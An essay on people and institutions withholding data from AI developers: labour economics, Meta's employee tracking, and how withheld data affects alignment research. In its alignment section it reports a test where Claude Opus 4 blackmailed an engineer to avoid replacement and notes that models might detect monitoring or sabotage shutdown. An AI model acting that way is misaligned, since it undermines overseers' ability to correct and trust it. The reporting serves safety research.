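Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Condensed matter physicists could get $170 and software engineers up to $120. These are advertised rates, and many people earn much less. Hollywood writers, directors and producers get $12 to $200 an hour for teaching AI models their jobs, according to a Guardian article summarised by AInauten. CBS News also lists doctors, air traffic controllers and improv actors among the people AI companies want.

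Some of these recruits come from professions that have fought over AI. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) recounts completing 20 AI training contracts for five platforms in eight months. She started looking for other income after a producer failed to pay her a six-figure sum. She heard about the work in an unofficial Facebook group for the Writers Guild, where one woman recommended Mercor because it paid writers $150 an hour. The guild's contract binds the studios but does not cover Mercor. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalism graduate describes labelling data for Meta after failing to find a newsroom staff job.

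A profession that is short of work will struggle to keep up a boycott because its unemployed members need the money from AI training work. Secrecy makes a boycott harder still. CBS News reports that job postings don't usually name the developer and that workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements. A union could find it very hard to learn which members had taken the work, and a writer who wanted to avoid one particular company might end up training its model.

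Some of the workers who train AI have organised to improve their pay and conditions rather than to stop the training. The Nation (2025) describes contract workers who graded answers from Google's AI and organised with the Alphabet Workers Union. Those hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. Hundreds of workers lost their jobs in the first months of 2025, so these workers had little job security, which weakened their bargaining position.

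### Employers who record their own staff

An employer can also get the data from people it already pays. Agents need examples of people doing ordinary computer tasks, which hardly anyone publishes. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI and now leads Meta's AI work, said in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere".

In April 2026 Meta began to install software that records its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots (Roytburg, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, 2026). Meta told staff that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work" (Ars Technica, *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use*, 2026). When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that nobody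 could opt out on a work laptop. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce (Platformer, *The week that Meta employees became training data*).

More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition to scrap the company's programme for turning employee activity into AI data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of the workforce before the layoffs. The petition cited the US law that protects workers who organise, The Jerusalem Post reports. In Britain, some Meta employees began recruiting for a union, United Tech and Allied Workers, and one told Tech Policy Press they needed only 500 members to win recognition. The union accused Meta of making staff train the systems meant to replace them, according to Allwork.Space.

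In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month it suspended the programme, but Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* attributes this to a data leak, not to the protests. The leak had made private conversations and performance data visible to staff across the company. A Meta vice president said the company had already "gathered sufficient data to assess the long-term value of the tool", Outlook Business reports. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it returned.

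The protests won short pauses in the recording and perhaps the promise of a choice about it. European law did more for staff there. According to Platformer, Meta never started recording them because of privacy and employment protections. Even if Meta were permanently banned from recording employees, it could still record paid contractors using the same programs.

Amazon captures its employees' mouse movements and workflows to train AI, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some workers in China have responded to similar pressure by handing over less than they seem to. Caixin Global describes a tool called "anti-distillation.skill", which rewrites the documents that employees must produce about their work. It replaces the important insights with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the real expertise for the employee. The tool drew more than four million views, though that doesn't show how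 many people used it.

This kind of refusal is easy, needs no union and is hard for an employer to detect. It fits the experiment by Cullen and colleagues, in which workers became less willing to document their work once they knew it could train AI. It could delay an employer's plans, but it can't win better terms, because the employer doesn't know that anyone is refusing. It also resembles data poisoning if the employer trains a system on documents it wrongly believes are complete.

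### What it costs to replace a refusal

Suppose a profession withholds its help, and a developer needs 50,000 hours of expert work to teach a model the profession's main skills. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $5 million. If the developer hires 500 experts who each work 40 hours a week, they can finish in two and a half weeks.

The 50,000 hours are an assumption, but they seem plausible. OpenAI collected 600,000 pieces of feedback from physicians, which would have taken 50,000 hours at five minutes each. At an average of $100 an hour, what Mercor paid its contractors in the first half of 2026 would cover about 80 projects of this size.

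A boycott would have to be almost total to slow such a project down. In a profession with 100,000 members, the developer needs 500. If 99 per cent refuse, 1,000 are still available. If 99.9 per cent refuse, the remaining 100 could finish in twelve and a half weeks. If the developer had to quadruple its pay to attract them, the bill would rise to $20 million, which a large developer could easily afford if it expected to sell the model to the whole profession.

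Real projects take longer than this, because the developer has to find the experts, check their work and discard what is poor. It may also need ten times as many hours. But developers are also trying to reduce the hours they need. Mercor bought Deeptune, which has recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Where software can mark the result, an expert may only have to design the task. According to Qiezi, some researchers think such environments could partly replace human feedback.

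Refusals can cause longer delays in a very small field. If only ten people have the skill, they would need almost two and a half years to supply 50,000 hours, and each refusal would add months. This supports Vincent's case for small groups with rare knowledge. However, a developer might decide that such a small field isn't worth the effort, or train a model to do the routine parts and leave the rest to the ten experts.

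The example also shows why members sell. Each of the 500 experts works 100 hours and earns $10,000. Suppose the model then reduces every member's income by $1,000 a year. The profession loses $100 million a year, twenty times the developer's one-time payment, but each of the 500 is $9,000 better off after the first year. They would probably have lost the $1,000 anyway, since somebody else would have taken the job. The ten publishers face the same dilemma, but here it involves 100,000 members who mostly don't know one another.

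### Data that money can't hurry

Some data takes years to collect, no matter how many people a developer pays. If doctors first prescribe a drug in 2026, nobody can know its five-year outcomes before 2031. Hospitals already have five-year records for older drugs and can refuse to share them. If every hospital refused, a developer would have to follow its own patients for five years. But a single willing hospital group or a public database could end the delay.

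Learning about rare complications takes many patients as well as time. If a complication affects one patient in 10,000, a developer needs the records of about 10 million patients to find 1,000 cases. A hospital group with 500,000 patients would have about 50 cases, so its refusal to share them would hardly matter. A pool of 300 million patients, the size of Epic's, would have about 30,000, and the developer would have few other sources for that many. Experts could write imaginary cases, but only of complications they already know about, so a model trained on those would not learn about a side effect that no doctor has noticed.

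People who work on confidential files often have no right to sell them. A lawyer can quickly invent a contract dispute for a developer, but can't lawfully hand over a client's papers. Developers still want real files. OpenAI and Handshake AI asked contractors to upload documents, spreadsheets and other files from past or current jobs, together with the original request for the work, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. OpenAI supplied a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove private details. A former employer could object, but only if it learned of the upload.

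Foody argues that a model also needs information about how a particular company does a task, given its systems, policies and standards. Developers can't get this by hiring another firm's staff. But the company usually wants the agent and owns the records, so it has little reason to withhold them. Its employees might still refuse to cooperate, using tools like the Chinese one.

Withholding data could delay automation by years where the data records events that take time to happen, only a few organisations hold it, and they can keep it private. Predicting the long-term effects of new treatments is an example. Withholding could probably cause only a short delay where a few hundred people can demonstrate the skill, as in contract review, scriptwriting and much office work. Where a long delay is possible, the power to refuse belongs mainly to hospitals and companies, not to the people whose jobs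 are at risk.

People may be able to slow automation more by refusing to use a model than by refusing to train it. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, so even a model that learned to write scripts in a month would not automatically take over scriptwriting. Similarly, hospitals might hesitate to let a capable model diagnose patients alone if a medical college withheld its approval.

### Programming as a test

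Programming comes closest to a test of what happens when the supply of new public data collapses. New questions on Stack Overflow have almost vanished since 2022, yet AI has become much better at programming. When Meta announced its recording programme, it told staff that models already "excel at research and technical skills like coding". Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, as Platformer noted. So progress in automating a field can continue even after its experts have nearly stopped posting in public.

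An organised refusal by programmers might still have worked. AI developers already had 15 years of answers to train on, so no model had to do without them. Programmers also kept publishing code elsewhere, taking paid work from AI developers and using chatbots, and a boycott would have tried to stop all of this. Better AI also partly caused the fall in posts, and nobody can say how fast the models would have improved if people had kept posting.

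Software can also check code, but no such test exists for a doctor's advice. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that public tests of AI agents cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells tests like these, so it has an interest in pointing out the gaps. Still, the difference suggests that doctors could do more to delay the measurement of AI in their field than programmers could in theirs.

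### What each sector has won

The four sectors have won quite different terms, and some of the gains go to owners or hosts instead of the people who made the data:

| | Hollywood | News | Forums | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Studios must tell the unions about some paid licences for AI training | Voluntary reports on how chatbots use articles, if developers agree to send them | None before a sale | Varies by country; patients often hear late |
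| Consent | Actors control replicas of themselves, but not training on their films | Publishers can refuse within the limits of the law and their blocks; reporters rarely can | Users can't withdraw old posts | Patients can opt out in England and, from 2029, in the EU; few rights over de-identified US records |
| Payment | Pay for replicas, but no guaranteed share of training fees | Mostly large publishers; Le Monde's journalists get a share | Platforms only | None for patients, and no clear gain for doctors |
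| Credit | AI text can't reduce a writer's credit | Links or source names in some answers | Stack Overflow's deal credits the site; authors rarely get credit | Not in dispute |
| Limits on replacement | Writers can't be made to use AI; synthetic performers must add "significant additional value" | No general limit | Stack Overflow's moderators can remove suspected AI answers | None from these disputes |

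Hollywood has the strongest limits on replacing workers with AI, although its writers and actors control less of their data than publishers do. Publishers have earned more from their data, but that money doesn't protect reporters' jobs.

Publishers may themselves automate reporters' work. McClatchy, an American newspaper group, used a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to rewrite its reporters' stories for different lengths, formats and audiences, according to Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*. A reporter in Tacoma noticed that a colleague's feature had reappeared in choppy prose without the colleague's byline. Blocking AI crawlers would not have helped, because the newspaper already had the story. The reporters' union, the NewsGuild, made AI policy a central issue in its contract campaign.

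Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union said in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but no other sector in the table has won comparable limits. In *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, the law firm Jackson Lewis tells employers to expect further demands on consent, payment and training data. Forum users would find collective bargaining hard to copy because they have no employer to bargain with.

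Courts can also limit employers' ability to replace workers with AI. Caixin Global reports that Chinese courts have begun to rule that an AI upgrade doesn't automatically justify unilateral action by an employer. Workers there could benefit from such rulings whether or not they had withheld any data.

### Whether payment speeds automation up

Some people who want to slow automation object to selling data even on good terms. A licence removes the risk of a lawsuit, which may make investors and customers more willing to fund or buy an AI product. It can also give the developer cleaner data and access to unpublished archives, and give people a reason to produce more of what the developer needs. A union that gets a share of the fees may become less willing to oppose the product. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion.

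The objection is strongest for data that developers could not otherwise get. The clearest example is the work of Mercor's contractors, most of whom would never have written or graded these tasks without the pay. The objection is much weaker for published text that developers have already copied, because paying for it raises their costs without improving the model, though it may give them legal certainty.

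Vincent argued in November 2025 that clear rules benefit anyone who doesn't expect to be a "big winner" from AI in the long term, even if training data costs more in the short term. This is a good reply to developers who resist paying, but it does little to address the fear that payment will speed up automation. Advocates of payment can say that most professions can't hold out long enough to cause much delay, so their members would do better to get paid. The cost estimate supports this for skills that a few hundred experts can teach.

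Payment still has to reach the people who lose work. In the example, the developer pays 500 experts $5 million, and the other 99,500 members get nothing. A levy on the model's sales, paid into a fund for the whole profession, would spread the money more fairly, regardless of who had sold their help. But the developer would have little reason to agree to one if it could hire the 500 directly. To get a levy, the profession would need a law, or control over something the 500 couldn't supply, such as official approval or access to patients' records.

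## What withholding does to the data that alignment work needs

Some of the data that people withhold from AI developers helps to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to check whether they do. Researchers call a model misaligned if it does not behave as intended. It might, for example, deceive its users or sabotage an attempt to shut it down. Withholding this data could make models less safe or hide their faults. But withholding test questions could help, because developers learn little from testing a model on questions it has already trained on.

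Alignment-relevant data falls into four main kinds. AI developers and platforms withhold much of it from independent researchers.

| Data | Who holds it | Who is refusing | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text that shapes behaviour | Writers, publishers and archives such as Common Crawl | Mostly reputable news sites | How text about AI affects small models, but not how publishers' blocks affect alignment |
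| Expert and public judgments used in post-training | Developers and the firms that recruit experts | Few experts, but developers keep most of the results private | How well AI-written examples can replace human ones in a few tests |
| Unseen tests and qualified graders | Independent evaluators, professional bodies and developers | Evaluators who keep their questions private | That training on a test can hide faults |
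| Conversation logs, incident records and platform data | Developers and platforms | Developers and platforms | How much access researchers have lost, but not what this does to safety |

### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining data includes a great deal of writing about AI, from research papers to science fiction. To test whether this writing affects a model's behaviour, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text without most discussion of AI. For the other two, the researchers added AI-generated documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then gave every model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often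 it chose the misaligned one.

| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

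The difference persisted after all four models had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. These are small models answering two-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources to train each one only once. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

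Anthropic has found something similar in its own models. In a 2025 test with a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's safety training didn't cover situations like this, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. When the researchers trained a model on AI-written documents about the company's principles and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

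Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil". That claim is stronger than the experiments support, since good stories could help even if bad ones had not caused the problem. Silicon Canals (2026), a technology site, presented science fiction as the proven cause and later published a correction.

These results give writers almost no leverage. A novelist who keeps a story about a murderous computer out of the training data may, if anything, make the model slightly better behaved. A novelist whose fictional AIs behave well has little to sell, because developers can generate such stories themselves. Anthropic saw a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of generated stories, which would be about one token in 700,000 of a ten-trillion-token training set.

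Researchers disagree about when the good examples need to appear. Tice and colleagues found that adding them near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short reflections on a set of written values into about 10 per cent of documents. Models trained on these reflections from the beginning chose better in moral dilemmas than models given them only at the end. The gap was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for a model with 3 billion trained on five times as much text. If this trend continues, developers will find it harder to correct a poor mixture of text late in training, and the makeup of the whole web will matter more.

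### Which news sites block AI crawlers

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared about 4,000 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets, classified as reputable or as misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23 per cent in September 2023.

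The gap is smaller for blocks that a crawler can't ignore. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of each kind of site refused them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) points out that site owners often get their settings from their hosting platform, so some blocks are also weak evidence of what a publisher wants.

Unlike Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) looked at training data, in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They found that 55.4 per cent of outlets with a good record for accuracy blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7 per cent of outlets with a poor one. They also found that the accurate outlets' share of the text in FineWeb, the filtered collection of web pages, fell from 0.46 per cent in the 2020 release to 0.26 per cent in the 2025 release. In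 a release of 170 billion tokens, that would be a fall from about 780 million tokens to 440 million.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the share of strongly partisan sites had grown. Their estimates of the increase range from 12 to over 50 per cent, depending on the measure and the period, so the direction is more reliable than the size. They don't claim that blocking caused either change. They also didn't find that the text had become worse in general, and the share that an automated grader rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since.

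Neither study tested whether models had learned more falsehoods as a result. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, whose small model did worse on questions containing false statements when trained without sites that block AI crawlers. Blocking may therefore make a model slightly easier to mislead. Developers could correct for this by giving the remaining accurate sources more weight, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest.

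A developer can also buy data that others can't crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list six newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, that allow OpenAI's crawlers but block its competitors'. The loss of accurate news is therefore likely to be worst for universities and small developers that build open models from Common Crawl. Outside researchers often use open models for alignment experiments because they can see what data the models were trained on.

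### Expert and public judgments

Experts have mostly sold their judgments to AI developers, so there is little evidence of how refusing would affect alignment. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a developer could replace some of those judgments.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three fictional tests, one of them the blackmail scenario. Training it first on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation cut the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without the revision, the rate was 19 per cent.

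People still wrote the constitution, but they worked for the developer. If doctors, ethicists or members of the public refused to help, Anthropic could probably still teach Claude to follow its principles, but those who refused would lose a chance to influence what the principles are. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses the same kind of training to try to instil compassion for animals. It is unclear how different a model would be if outsiders had supplied more of the judgments. Three tests of extreme behaviour also can't show whether AI-written advice is good enough for a hospice nurse or a family lawyer.

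Developers' secrecy about their own training data more clearly hinders alignment work. Training on data with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave much more widely. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to predict such failures by having an AI read the training examples before training. Removing the examples the AI flagged from a real dataset usually improved the resulting models' answers to multiple-choice questions, though any benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear. Outsiders can't use this method on a commercial model if its developer keeps the training data private.

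The public datasets that researchers use in place of withheld data have gaps. Tice and colleagues found that open safety data mostly trains models to refuse dangerous requests from users, and covers little about AIs that deceive people or seek power. They think this gap explains why their best-behaved model became slightly worse after post-training. An expert who wants to help alignment research could contribute examples to a public dataset and still refuse to sell them to a single company.

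### Tests that models have not seen

The best safety argument for withholding data is that training a model on scenarios similar to a test can make it look safer on that test than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those scenarios, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

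A model can also learn about a test by accident, from articles that describe it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. As Silicon Canals notes, later models may have encountered descriptions of it. Good scores from those models are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a famous test might behave well only on that test. New questions, like LiveMedBench's recent medical cases, avoid this problem for a while.

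Safety researchers may also have reason to keep some of their own writing away from crawlers. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model detect when someone is watching, and they suggest that developers filter out such text in some cases. A researcher who shares the material privately doesn't have to trust every company that trains on the web to do that filtering.

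Keeping tests secret also prevents other researchers from checking whether the questions are fair and from repeating the results. Tice and colleagues released all their questions, models and data, which makes their work easy to verify but makes the questions less useful for testing future models. Tests are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because evaluators have to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them for training.

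Vincent thinks the need for fresh tests will also improve consent and record-keeping. When developers scraped the web for pretraining, they could ignore who wrote each page. But a claim that a model gives good medical advice compares the model with particular doctors, and a buyer or regulator will want to know who they were. Data Leverage predicts that developers will have to rebuild relationships with the people who make their data, starting with evaluation. Vincent also suggests that the "data guilds" he favours could help decide when a task is safe, meaningful or socially useful.

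Experts who are hard to replace might also be able to demand safety checks. A medical college could, for example, refuse to grade a model until the developer had fixed its advice on overdoses. But Vincent gives no example of a profession that has won a safety check this way, and a developer that isn't required to have its model graded might release it anyway, after fewer doctors had looked at it. The threat would be much stronger if hospitals or regulators refused to accept a model without the college's approval.

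### Conversation logs and incident records

The best evidence of how AI models treat people is the millions of real conversations that their developers hold and rarely share. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access to leading models depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending prompts and reading the answers. Evaluators who get a model before its release rarely get it more than a few weeks early.

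Researchers have had to find conversations in other ways. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), they asked people who believed a chatbot had harmed them to send in their logs. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 conversations donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, but only 145 were usable because many of the others were role-play or too short.

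Donated logs can show what a harmful conversation looks like, but they are a poor guide to how common such conversations are. If one user in 1,000 has had one, and those users are ten times as likely as others to donate, about one donor in 100 will have had one. A researcher who didn't account for the difference in donation rates would overestimate the problem tenfold. People who are ashamed of what they told a chatbot may be less likely to donate, which would lead to an underestimate. A developer could check the true figure in its own records.

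The people in these conversations could withhold them from the developer by turning off the training setting. This protects their privacy, but it may also keep their logs out of any dataset the company later shares with researchers. No one outside the companies knows whether people in distress opt out more often than others.

### Forum and web data

Platforms that closed their data to AI companies also closed it to academics. Researchers from Britain, Germany and South Africa warned that 2023 changes at Reddit, X and TikTok would in many cases make research harder, according to the University of Bath's *Study warns API restrictions by social media platforms threaten research*. This matters for alignment partly because people discuss their experiences with chatbots on these platforms and partly because researchers need to see how AI-generated posts spread there.

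Reddit's terms, which Stephen Downes quotes on his blog, let researchers use its data for non-commercial work but not share the data or any model trained on it, so other researchers can't rerun the analysis on the same posts. Getting access has also been difficult. Researchers at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab waited months for an answer and got one only through a personal contact at Reddit, according to their account in Fast Company Middle East. In October 2025 a speaker at an academic conference said that a research programme Reddit had promised had still not appeared, according to Snurb's *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (2025).

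Google began paying Reddit for live access to its data in early 2024. This is the clearest case of a large developer buying data that independent researchers struggled to get. Facebook also restricted researchers' access, on privacy grounds, while giving private companies less restricted data for free, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025).

Archives have lost material too. Engadget reported in *Reddit is restricting its availability to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that Reddit now lets the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, save only Reddit's homepage. Reddit told The Verge that AI companies had been scraping its posts through the archive. Even paid access can be limited. Since August 2026, customers of the commercial analytics service Brandwatch have been able to see only 13 months of Reddit's history (Brandwatch 2026).

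News researchers face a similar gap. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl. The number of articles per month drops noticeably from mid-2023, around when many publishers began blocking Common Crawl's crawler. *Infini-News* doesn't claim to prove the cause, but it warns that more recent articles may come disproportionately from outlets that don't block the crawler. Someone using the collection to test whether chatbots repeat false news would have fewer reliable reports to check the chatbots' answers against.

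Although the loss of access is well documented, its effect on safety is not. The argument that it harms alignment depends on studies researchers would otherwise have done and faults they would have found, which are hard to count. Some of the lost data probably mattered little to alignment, and researchers can still test public chatbots without any platform's help.

### Ways to withhold data without shutting out researchers

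EU copyright law lets research organisations, unlike companies, mine works whose owners have reserved their rights. But this only lets a university copy pages it can reach. A site can still block the university's crawler, and Common Crawl doesn't have to collect the page. A robots.txt file can admit a named research crawler, but it can't admit Common Crawl for universities alone, because companies use the same archive.

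A trusted intermediary can hold data that its owner doesn't want to publish. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) studied ChatGPT and Gemini conversations that people had agreed to share for payment through a company called Measure Protocol. The researchers received the conversations without the users' names and kept them on secure systems. This approach lets users choose whether to share their conversations, but the data is biased towards willing donors, as other donated logs are.

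SOMAR (2026), a social media archive at the University of Michigan, runs a secure environment where approved researchers can analyse public posts from Meta's platforms. Since December 2025, researchers have had to apply to Meta for access. An intermediary can protect data without deciding who sees it, so Meta can still refuse a critic.

Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI developers. The delusional spirals study recommends that companies put anonymised records of harm into secure repositories, including borderline cases that might give early warning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests letting trusted evaluators run controlled searches of training data. Evaluators could then check, without copying the data, whether a model had trained on a test. This should also reassure publishers whose licensed articles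 were in the data.

The EU has gone furthest towards making access compulsory. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT and Reddit as very large services under its Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). From January 2027 both will have to open internal data to approved researchers who study risks to society. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right to data already public on the service, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the law to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers from news sites.

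In the United States, by contrast, researchers have depended largely on persuasion. Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Reddit's chief executive to ask about researchers' access.

The European law may not reach the data that alignment researchers want most. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that research channels on other platforms have limited who gets access and left gaps in the data. The EU also classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that this covers how it retrieves information but not how it converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could treat the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, researchers may be able to study how ChatGPT cites newspapers but not how it responds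 to someone who is suicidal.
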